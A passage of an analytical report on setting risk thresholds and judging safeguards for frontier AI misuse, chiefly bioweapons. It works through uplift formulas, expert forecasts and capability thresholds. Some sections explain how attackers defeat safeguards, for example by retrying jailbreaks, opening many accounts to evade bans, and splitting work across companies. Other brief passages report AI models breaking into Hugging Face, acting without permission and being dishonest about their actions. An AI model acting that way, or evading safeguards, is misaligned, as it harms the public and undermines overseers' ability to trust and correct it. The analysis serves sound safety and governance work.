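Extended to an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the Dutch formula would permit a chance of 1 in 10 trillion a year. The median expert estimate for a human-caused epidemic of that size is 0.3% a year, which is 30 billion times as high. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the formula applies to a nuclear plant and the estimate covers the entire world. Nobody can therefore simply copy a limit from another industry.

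### As low as reasonably practicable

A single limit gives an operator no reason to reduce a risk that is already just below it, so many industries use two. The activity may not go ahead if its risk is above the upper limit, and the operator doesn't have to do anything more if the risk is below the lower one. Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle from Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. This means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

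This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose an AI model's risk lies between the two limits, and the developer is considering three more safeguards, each of which would prevent $20 million of expected harm a year. They cost $5 million, $30 million and $400 million. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify only the first. Under ALARP, the developer would probably also have to adopt the second, because $30 million is not grossly disproportionate to $20 million, but it could decline the third.

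ALARP is attractive for AI partly because people who disagree about a model's total risk might still agree that a particular safeguard is worth adding. But they would need some estimate of the total to know whether the model was between the limits where ALARP applies. Koessler and colleagues also report complaints from other fields that the principle is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation.

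### What makes these numbers usable

Engineers check the aviation limit by combining the rates of failures that happen often enough to count. They can't wait for whole aircraft to fail, because a single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. Suppose an aircraft has two pumps, can land safely with either, and each pump fails once in 100,000 flight-hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, which is within the limit. The engineers need data on single pumps and a good understanding of what could stop both at once, such as contaminated fluid.

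The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) attributes aviation's success with numerical limits to having both failure data and well-understood mechanisms. AI developers have little of either, because there are few past incidents to count, models may fail in unprecedented ways, and the harm depends on how people and institutions respond.

Deliberate misuse is harder still to estimate, because an attacker looks for the weakest safeguard and can try again after a failure, whereas a pump fails by chance. In a later report, the Frontier Model Forum notes that risk management in industries such as aviation is designed more for unintentional failures than for misuse. Researchers have long argued about whether the same methods suit terrorism. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, describes two analysts, Bunn and Mueller,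 who used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached vastly different conclusions.

Regulators also have a public mandate to choose a limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, consulted the public on its safety goals. An AI company that sets its own risk tolerance is deciding, without such a mandate, how much risk other people will bear, so its choice is less legitimate even if the number is sensible.

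### From attempts to added events

It is still possible to write down what an estimate for AI would have to contain. In its simplest form, it is

attempts per year × baseline success × (uplift − 1) = added events per year

"Attempts" means serious attempts by anyone to cause the harm. Baseline success is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model. Uplift is a multiple here, so an uplift of 1 means the model has no effect.

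Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and the model multiplies that chance by 1.4. Without the model, there would be an average of 0.02 successes a year, or one every 50 years. The model would add 0.008 a year, or one every 125 years. If the tolerance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the same as the upper British nuclear limit, the added risk is 80 times the tolerance.

All these inputs are invented, so the table shows what happens when they change by a factor of ten. For uplift, the factor of ten applies to the gain over 1, which is the part the formula uses.

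| Change to the example | Added events per year | Compared with the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008 | 80 times |
| 2 attempts | 0.0008 | 8 times |
| 200 attempts | 0.08 | 800 times |
| Baseline success of 0.01% | 0.0008 | 8 times |
| Baseline success of 1% | 0.08 | 800 times |
| Uplift of 1.04 | 0.0008 | 8 times |
| Uplift of 5 | 0.08 | 800 times |
| 2 attempts and baseline success of 0.01% | 0.00008 | 0.8 times |

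Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a tenfold change in any of them has the same effect, but multiplying the uplift itself by ten, from 1.4 to 14, has a larger effect and gives 0.26 added events a year. No single tenfold reduction brings the model within the tolerance, but two together do. The assumption people know least about therefore decides the result.

The uplift is probably not the most uncertain input. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the 95% interval for uplift in success at a typical laboratory task ran from 0.74 to 2.62. If those figures applied to whole attacks, the example would give anything from 0.005 fewer events a year to 0.032 more, and the upper end is only four times the original estimate. The number of attempts and their baseline success could each easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which together would give a range from 0.00008 to 0.8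 that better tests of the model would not narrow.

The number of attempts may also rise, because more people may try an attack if they hear that an AI model makes it easier. Suppose that release doubles the attempts from 20 to 40. Successes would then rise from 0.02 to 0.056 a year, an increase of 0.036. That is 4.5 times the increase in the original example, although the model's uplift for each attacker is the same.

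The formula also counts successful attacks rather than catastrophes. If only one in ten successful attacks became a catastrophe, the original example would give 0.0008 added catastrophes a year, which is still eight times the tolerance.

### Laboratory tasks and whole attacks

The uplift of 1.4 in the example happens to equal the trial's best estimate for a typical laboratory task. The uplift for a whole attack could be larger or smaller.

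If an attack required three such tasks and the model multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of about 2.7. But in the trial, the group with AI was no more likely to complete the whole core sequence. People who get through one step only because a model helped them may be more likely to fail at the next. The trial also covered only the laboratory part of an attack.

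The people who benefit from the model may also account for only part of the risk. This may be why the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success rates to only slightly more than double the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. Their median estimate for 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they assumed that a future trial would find a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without it.

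Both numbers could be right if attacks by novices account for 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3%, and skilled attackers and laboratory accidents, which the forecast also covered, account for the other 0.2. If novices then succeed five times as often and nothing else changes, their contribution rises to 0.5 points and the total to 0.7%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but the same split gives 1.2% for a tenfold increase, close to the 1.3% they estimated for a scenario in which half of the AI group succeeded.

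### What the forecasters estimated

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the largest expert survey on this subject, got its median estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% by asking participants directly for the yearly risk of an epidemic. They answered first for the world they expected in 2028, then for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some ability.

With this method, experts don't have to estimate each link in the chain, but it hides where they disagree. Two experts who both say 1.5% might have quite different views about the number of attackers and their chance of success.

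In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the precautions would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, so an acceptable level of risk for a model means little unless it specifies which precautions are in place.

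One of the study's scenarios has already happened. Most participants thought AI would not match the top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did by April 2025. If the experts' conditional estimates were reliable, their forecast should then have risen from 0.3% to about 1.5%. Yet the median in the institute's later survey, which accompanied the trial by Hong and colleagues, was again 0.3%. The later survey had a different mix of participants and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to treat 1.5% as the known risk of a model with that ability.

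The later survey also showed that forecasters disagree widely. Of the 77 participants, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter put it at 1% or higher, at least 200 times as much. If the tolerance were 1 in 10,000 (0.01%), the first group would consider the whole world's risk within the limit, and the second would consider it at least 100 times too high.

Subject expertise didn't make people better at predicting the trial. The median virologist expected 40% of the group with AI to complete the core tasks, while the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting other events, expected 16%. The true figure was about 5%. When participants learned this, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median among those who answered both times fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best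 it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These forecasters had overestimated how well novices using AI would do in the laboratory, whereas the earlier group had underestimated how soon a model would do well on a written test, so a company can't correct for both errors by adjusting every forecast in the same direction.

### From a capability test to a yearly risk

Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, tried to calculate the risk one link at a time. Earlier attempts had been limited. In one, also from 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, asked experts to turn benchmark scores into estimates of risk.

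Righetti considered only epidemics that individuals or very small groups cause deliberately, so the results leave out states, large terrorist groups and agents that don't spread between people. The calculation has six inputs:

- the number of people with a given level of training;
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory;
- the share who would get past the practical obstacles, including the police;
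- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

(Righetti labels the third input as the share whom the authorities would stop, but his totals come out roughly right only if it is the share who get through.)

He gathered evidence for these inputs from past cases, interviews, surveys and similar events in other fields. He then compared the present with a future in which AI had passed two tests. In the first, AI would enable an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make an influenza virus, as measured in a randomised trial. In the second, AI would help such people write an attack plan that a panel of security experts rated satisfactory.

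The number of people able to carry out an attack rose from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly risk of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to about 1.0%. The risk rose by a smaller factor because most of the people who gained the ability would be less likely to try. Righetti assumes that biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience are ten times as likely to attempt an attack as people with only a bachelor's degree. His inputs therefore imply that these biologists account for about three-quarters of the present risk, although there are only 150,000 of them.

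The sevenfold increase also depends on indirect effects that neither test would measure. Righetti assumed that AI would double the success rate of the trained biologists and that an easier attack would double the share of less-trained people willing to try. Without the second assumption, the same inputs give a little over a fourfold increase.

The table compares these results with the surveys. The events differ somewhat, so the multiples are more comparable than the percentages.

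| Estimate | Event, per year | Before | With more capable AI | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 expert survey | Human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by an individual or very small group | 0.15% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers | As above | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 |
| Later survey, supposing a fivefold laboratory uplift | Human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 |

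The estimates in the first three rows are fairly close, but they are not independent. Righetti was one of the researchers behind the 2025 survey and used forecasting data in his own work. His reviewers had seen his estimates before they gave theirs. He puts the risk with more capable AI between 0.15% and about 13%, and the low end of that range equals his central estimate for the present.

The death tolls are even less certain. Righetti's estimate of expected deaths rises from 2,000 a year to 14,000, an increase worth about $100 billion at $8.75 million a life. But he describes 2,000 as the median of his simulations, and multiplying 0.15% by his central figure of 2.5 million deaths in an epidemic gives 3,750. A calculation of expected harm should use the average, which is higher still because a few simulated epidemics are enormous. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common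 skewed distribution that fits his range well, the average is about 8,000 deaths a year at present.

Righetti concludes that more capable AI would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for which he uses a figure of $100 billion. This comparison is doubtful because his $100 billion already allows for the low chance that the harm occurs, while OpenAI's definition covers only how large the harm must be for its framework to apply. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would be severe by that definition, however unlikely it was. OpenAI's framework has no figure for expected yearly harm to compare with his result.

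### Deriving a capability threshold

Given this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues recommend against basing a release decision on a risk estimate alone. They propose that a company or regulator first set a risk threshold, then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm and work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. This level becomes the capability threshold. Release decisions should rely mainly on the capability threshold, because a company can test a model's abilities more reliably than it can estimate harm. The company may also estimate the risk directly, in case the capability threshold is set at the wrong level or is out of date.

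For the simple chain, the derivation takes one line:

largest acceptable uplift = 1 + tolerance / (attempts × baseline success)

With 20 attempts, a baseline success rate of 0.1% and a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the largest acceptable uplift is 1.005, meaning the model may raise an attacker's chance of success by no more than 0.5% of its original value. No trial could establish this, because at the success rates Hong and colleagues found, it would need about nine million people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift that small.

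The company would therefore have to tolerate more risk or have very good safeguards. If the safeguards stopped 99% of attackers from getting the model's help, the largest acceptable uplift would rise to 1.5, which a large trial could plausibly test.

The same calculation can show how much risk an existing threshold allows. Suppose a company counts uplift as meaningful under its framework only when a model doubles an attacker's chance of success. With the same inputs and no safeguards, a model just below that threshold would add almost 0.02 events a year, or about one every 50 years. The company would in effect be accepting about 200 times the tolerance of 1 in 10,000, perhaps without realising it. Raman and colleagues similarly observe that capability thresholds imply a tolerance for risk.

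Koessler and colleagues give several other reasons for writing the number down. A company that sets its limit before seeing a model's results will find it harder to persuade itself that the risk is acceptable. Using numbers also lets the company measure different dangers in the same units. Otherwise, its biological threshold might unintentionally allow many more expected deaths than its cyber threshold.

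### The case against a number, and some replies

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers that such limits would bind, thinks risk thresholds are too difficult to apply for now. It considers capability thresholds an effective compromise because companies can measure capabilities more easily than risk, and capabilities are more closely tied to danger than training compute is. The Forum says numerical risk thresholds could offer a more direct basis for decisions if reliable ways to estimate risk appear.

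The Forum is right about the quality of the estimates, and Koessler and colleagues agree. But a company that releases a model accepts some risk whether or not it has estimated it. The difficulty of estimating risk doesn't show that a capability threshold is in the right place. If nobody can say within a factor of 100 how much harm a model at the threshold would cause, then where the threshold should be is just as uncertain, even though the test scores look precise.

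A rough estimate can also settle a decision. If all the plausible inputs put a model's risk at 8 to 800 times the tolerance, the company knows it needs more safeguards, even though it doesn't know the exact risk. If the range is 0.8 to 80 times, the model may be within the tolerance, and the company has to decide how cautious to be.

Raman and colleagues suggest two possible rules for such cases. A company could require only that the average estimate of uplift be below the limit, or that the upper end of the confidence interval be below it. The second, stricter rule is a rule-out standard. If the limit were a doubling, the models in the trial by Hong and colleagues would fail this standard. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger study when the interval includes the limit.

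They state their own thresholds in words. For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the line if it is "substantially more useful" for malicious purposes than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. They set this line below the level they consider severe, to leave a margin of safety. For models with open weights, they would go further and consider a line halfway to the ability of a human expert. They also argue that some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards, because users can get around nearly all of them. Ignoring safeguards would make a risk estimate much higher than the harm a company expects, and it suits models with open weights better than hosted models with several layers of protection.

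"Substantial" is also imprecise. Raman and colleagues define it as more than detectable, but a small trial might miss a doubling and a huge one could detect a trivial improvement. They partly address this by saying that companies shouldn't have to treat every statistically significant gain as intolerable. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to run small, insensitive studies.

A deeper disagreement concerns benefits. Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks "absolute" and say no benefit could justify failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. Koessler and colleagues would always consider benefits when setting the limit, even if the company then had to ignore them when applying it. The second position is easier to defend, because somebody has to decide which risks are intolerable, and the break-even chance depends on the benefit.

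A fixed numerical limit can also be abused, because it gives assessors a reason to underestimate the risk. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate different steps, so that no one assessor controls the total. They also suggest that exceeding the limit might trigger a report to the board or a regulator, or further tests with outside evaluators, instead of automatically blocking the release.

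It would make sense for each estimate to come from whoever has the relevant information. The developer knows most about what its model can do, while governments have intelligence about how many people want to carry out an attack and what resources they have. A company working alone would have to guess the number of attempts, and could bring its total below the tolerance by guessing low.

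## How good must safeguards be before a model above the line is released?

When a company decides that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it usually still releases the model, with safeguards added. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The decision then depends on the risk that remains, so the company has to judge how much of the original risk its safeguards must remove.

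The break-even formula gives one answer. Let r be the share of the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and c the share of the benefit that they destroy by getting in the way of legitimate users. Release is better than withholding when

(1 − c)B > r × pH

Suppose again that general release is worth $2 billion, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and release without safeguards would carry a 1% chance of catastrophe. If the safeguards cost a tenth of the benefit, release is worthwhile as long as they remove more than 82% of the risk. A fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of catastrophe would be much stricter, requiring them to remove at least 99%.

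None of the frameworks compared earlier sets a percentage like this.

### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

OpenAI requires a High model's safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its staff set out the evidence in a Safeguards Report. They list the ways someone could cause severe harm with the model as OpenAI plans to release it, match each to particular safeguards, and describe how well those safeguards work. They also assess the remaining risk and note any weaknesses in the evidence.

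The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release or ask for more tests. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it can propose stronger ones or a different kind of release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the full board may reverse it.

OpenAI has to make at least one of three claims about every plausible known way that misuse of the model could lead to severe harm. The robustness claim is that users can't get dangerous help from the model because it refuses, even when they try to jailbreak it. The usage monitoring claim is that some users may get help, but automated systems and staff will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. The trust-based access claim is that the people who can use the model won't use it to cause severe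 harm.

OpenAI suggests illustrative measures for each claim. For robustness, it might look at how much effort red-teamers need to get past the refusals. For monitoring, it might look at how many harmful requests the monitors catch, how many of their alarms are correct, and how quickly staff fix a newly discovered jailbreak. OpenAI says it will choose a passing mark for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't give any, so an outsider can't tell, for example, how slow a jailbreak fix would have to be to stop a release.

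OpenAI used to test safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the model with the safeguards switched on. It has abandoned that method, which its framework now calls flawed. A model that refuses direct questions about pathogens would score very low on such a test, but the score would be little help in judging whether an attacker who kept trying after the first refusal would succeed.

### Why blocking 99% of attempts may not be enough

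If the safeguards block 99% of attempts to get dangerous help, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, by the earlier formula for repeated risks. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt.

| Share of attempts blocked | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
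| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Reducing the failure rate tenfold therefore only means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts. Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on the resources each attempt takes, which is why OpenAI suggests measuring red-teaming success relative to the resources used.

Real attempts are not independent, and this can make the result better or worse. Suppose one attacker in 100 has a method that always works, while the other 99 have methods that never do. The safeguards still block 99% of attempts on average, but trying again helps nobody. If the successful attacker publishes the method, however, the safeguards no longer stop anyone who reads it. A company should therefore worry more about a single jailbreak that works on most dangerous requests than about many scattered failures.

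### What monitoring and bans change

In the calculation above, the attacker can fail any number of times without consequences. Suppose instead that each blocked attempt has a 10% chance of leading the company to close the account. An attacker with one account then has only about a 9% chance of getting a request through before losing the account, compared with near certainty if they could keep trying forever.

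But if the attacker can open ten accounts, the chance rises to about 62%, almost as high as for 100 attempts without bans. Bans are much less effective if banned users can easily return. OpenAI accordingly lists identity checks among its possible safeguards and suggests testing how many accounts red-teamers can create without detection.

Monitoring can also work after the model has given a harmful answer. Suppose monitors have only a 20% chance of noticing each such answer, and their failures are independent. Someone who needs 20 answers over several months then has about a 1% chance of escaping notice, compared with 80% for someone who needs one answer. Monitoring is therefore more promising against a long biological project than against a cyberattack that needs a single working exploit and could be over before anybody reads the alert.

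In October 2024, Anthropic planned to combine four layers: controls on who gets access, classifiers that filter requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. For the slower monitoring, a model that needs little compute could scan everything, and a stronger model could examine whatever looked suspicious. Because this monitoring runs in the background, it can be more thorough without making users wait.

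If two layers of safeguards each stop 90% of attackers, only 1% get past both, provided the second works as well against attackers who beat the first as against anyone else. Two classifiers trained on similar examples may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds little. Vetting or a limit on accounts is more likely to fail for different reasons.

An attacker can also divide the work between companies so that none of them sees anything alarming. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, therefore recommends sharing warning signs across companies and governments, as one of nine measures against biological attacks that use AI. Restricting information and materials may stop a person working alone, but a well-funded group is harder to block and may be easier to deter with a high chance of getting caught.

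### How companies and outsiders test safeguards

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires safeguards that "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's knowledge of weapons. To justify releasing its first ASL-3 model in 2025, Anthropic used automated tests, human red-teaming, a bug bounty that paid outsiders for finding jailbreaks, and evidence of how quickly it could respond to them. It also ran a preliminary uplift trial with a recently discovered jailbreak. The trial was useful because a jailbreak that produces vague or wrong answers is much less dangerous than one that gives an attacker the model's full ability.

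In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all of its hundreds of bounty participants combined, though it expected that it might later face more sophisticated attackers, including state-backed teams. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes how the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Anthropic counted the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

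According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, the automated system did better than the human participants in 23 of 24 tests and found the weaknesses within 48 hours. This is encouraging evidence that Anthropic can find flaws, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards are good. A better search finds more flaws in the same safeguards, and the company then has to fix them and search again.

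Comparing two searches can, however, help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose the human testers find 20 jailbreaks, the automated system finds 40, and 10 are on both lists. The system has found half of the humans' jailbreaks, so if it finds half of all jailbreaks, there are about 80 in total. Together the two searches have found 50 different jailbreaks, which leaves about 30. The true number is probably higher, because jailbreaks that are hard for people to find are likely to be hard for the system too. Even so, a company that published the overlap would give outsiders a much better idea of the remaining danger than one that published only which search found more.

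Outsiders also test safeguards. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested four leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts. It looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a whole area, such as biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but hundreds for each of the other two. The cost of finding one differed by a factor of more than 100.

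The first two models could still be vulnerable despite their clean results, because FAR.AI used only publicly documented techniques and left out more complex and expensive attacks. Even for random attacks of the same kind, 1,000 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). FAR.AI also didn't measure how useful the answers would have been to a real attacker. The test is best at identifying inadequate safeguards, and it found that two of the four developers hadn't stopped attacks with known defences.

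Biosecurity experts who test chatbots for the companies have also criticized the safeguards. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) recounts their statements to the New York Times. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one company had added safeguards after his testing, but he considered them insufficient. Another expert compared the current protections to a "flimsy wooden fence". The companies replied that the answers reflected public information and didn't enable real-world harm. Both positions could be partly right, since an alarming answer shows that a safeguard failed but not how much the answer would have helped an attacker.

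### From test results to a safety case

Test results have to support a conclusion about the release as a whole. One way to organise them is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries.

A safety case against misuse might start with 100 people who want to use a model for an attack. The developer argues that refusals and classifiers will defeat 90 of them, and that monitors will stop eight of the remaining ten. If all 100 are equally dangerous, the safeguards remove 98% of the risk. That would be enough for the break-even test at the start of this section, which required 82%, but not for the limit of 1 in 10,000, which required 99%.

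Writing the argument down lets a reviewer challenge each step. If the evidence shows only that the monitors stop at least half of the people who reach them, the developer can claim no more than 95%. The argument doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable, though. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to define "unacceptable".

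OpenAI adopted the term "safety case" in autumn 2026. On 28 September, it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new levels of ability bring new complexity. On 18 November, it said it had introduced them.

But the September guidelines concern whether to continue training a model, and cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved. They were mainly a response to models that had acted outside their instructions. A developer could satisfy them and still know little about whether a terrorist could get help from the finished model.

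### Evidence about users and evidence about the model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats these two dangers separately. To argue that a model won't cause severe harm on its own initiative, the company can claim that the model can't cause such harm alone, has the right values, follows instructions, is under effective oversight, or lacks the access it would need.

Some of this evidence is irrelevant to misuse, and some could count against a release. A model that follows instructions exactly is less likely to exceed its orders, but it is also more useful to a criminal unless it refuses harmful requests. A model that never helps users build weapons might still break out of a test environment while trying to finish a harmless task.

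The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 is mostly for the second problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that it checks every token (a word or part of a word) that a model processes, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds roughly 20% to the computing required. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Similar technology might catch a malicious user, but OpenAI would have to test it for that purpose. The model's own conduct was also why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead without permission.

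Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion on misalignment with eight main claims. One is that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and another is that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers can see which claims are weakest, but they can't combine "low" and "somewhat likely" into an overall risk to compare with a limit.

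### The cost of blocking legitimate users

A company can block more attacks by making its classifiers stricter, but most people who ask about pathogens or software flaws have good reasons. Suppose users send a million biology questions a day, of which 100 come from people planning an attack. A classifier that blocks 99% of the dangerous questions and 1% of the others will block 99 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 100 blocked questions is dangerous.

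Automatic bans would make this worse. If a biologist sent 1,000 questions a month, the classifier would block about ten of them. If each block carried a 10% chance of a ban, as in the earlier example, the biologist would have about a 63% chance of losing the account within a month. Companies therefore need further checks, such as human review, before they treat a blocked question as evidence of bad intent.

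Some scientists quoted by SFist warn that tighter limits on AI's biological abilities could hold back drug discovery and other medical advances. Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher, used an AI system called Evo to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. He said newer versions could generate proteins that help fight cancer but also create new toxins. A classifier given only a request for a protein design may not be able to distinguish between these uses.

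The developer also loses business. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the company's very aggressive filtering of biology among its costly choices. In the break-even formula, losing half the benefit instead of a tenth would require the safeguards to remove 90% of the risk instead of 82%. A stricter filter is worthwhile only if it reduces the remaining risk by enough to make up for the lost benefit.

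If a company restricts access to a model, it can relax the safeguards for people it has vetted, because the vetting compensates for the weaker filters. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic proposed to consider both how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial its work would be.

Anthropic now does this for cybersecurity on a large scale. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes the three tiers of the programme Anthropic announced in October 2026. The Defense tier covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Security teams, maintainers of open-source software and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply. The Red Team tier adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and only organisations can apply. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power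 grids and flight controls. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of this group.

Organisations in an earlier part of the programme found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. They might have found some of these with an ordinary model, but the number suggests that keeping defenders behind the public filters could leave many flaws undiscovered.

As a programme grows, vetting is less likely to keep every account out of the wrong hands. If one account in 10,000 ends up there, a group of 500 has about a 5% chance of including one, and a group of 20,000 has about an 86% chance. So it makes sense that the tier with the fewest restrictions is also the smallest. In the larger tiers, the company still needs monitoring and some limits on what the model will do.

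### Why open weights need a stricter test

None of OpenAI's three claims holds up well once a company publishes a model's weights. The company can't monitor people who run the model on their own computers, and it can't choose or ban them. Users can also train away the model's refusals.

RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) reports on a study of several such models. Steph Guerra, who led the work, said they were roughly as capable as the leading closed models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Researchers have tried to build safeguards that withstand tampering, but she says it is unclear whether they will ever succeed. She stresses that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack.

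A developer should therefore assume that almost all the original risk remains, which means r in the formula is close to 1. The developer has to show that the model is acceptable without safeguards, and should also test a version trained further on the dangerous task.

OpenAI carried out a worst-case study of this kind in 2025, before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They concluded that even this version did not reach the High level, and OpenAI published the original models' weights. This is a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses dangerous questions. But it depends on how well the researchers imitate an attacker, and attackers may have better methods a year later, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. The specially trained version should therefore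 be well below the threshold.

Some protection would remain even if a model above the threshold were released, because an attacker would still have to get materials and avoid detection. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their customers and orders, and governments can get better at detecting and containing outbreaks. But RAND warns that some of these defences will take years to build, and that several become less effective if the United States acts alone. A developer that relies on them to justify publishing a model's weights should count only the ones that already work.

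## What have labs done when a model came near the line?

Several times in 2025 and 2026, a company delayed a worrying model, gave it only to chosen users or dropped it, rather than just adding safeguards and releasing it. In one case, a government made the decision instead. Some of these decisions followed from a written threshold, but in other cases the company acted on a danger that its framework didn't cover.

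### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, Anthropic briefly delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet while it checked whether the model could help people make biological weapons. It concluded that the model was below the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards and released it later that month with the standard ASL-2 ones.

In this case the threshold worked much as its drafters would have hoped. Anthropic worried that the model might be over its written threshold and waited until it could tell. The delay was short because a little more analysis settled the question. Three months later, Anthropic couldn't determine whether Claude Opus 4 was over the threshold, and released it with ASL-3 safeguards instead of waiting longer.

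### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, only for cybersecurity work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the first partners, according to Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) reports that about 200 organisations, including the US government, had access by June.

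The evidence came from Anthropic's own tests, in which the model found zero-day flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. Anthropic did not treat this as crossing a threshold. The Mythos Preview *System card* states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

The model looked acceptable under that policy. Anthropic was unsure whether the model had reached CB-1, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and applied strong classifiers in case it had. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. In one trial, biologists with doctorates used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan they produced had critical shortcomings. Anthropic thought the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone, and it judged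 the overall catastrophic risk to be low too.

Anthropic withheld a model that its policy would have let it sell. The policy had no threshold for cyber misuse, and it used "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Thousands of computer break-ins at hospitals and banks could do enormous damage without reaching that scale.

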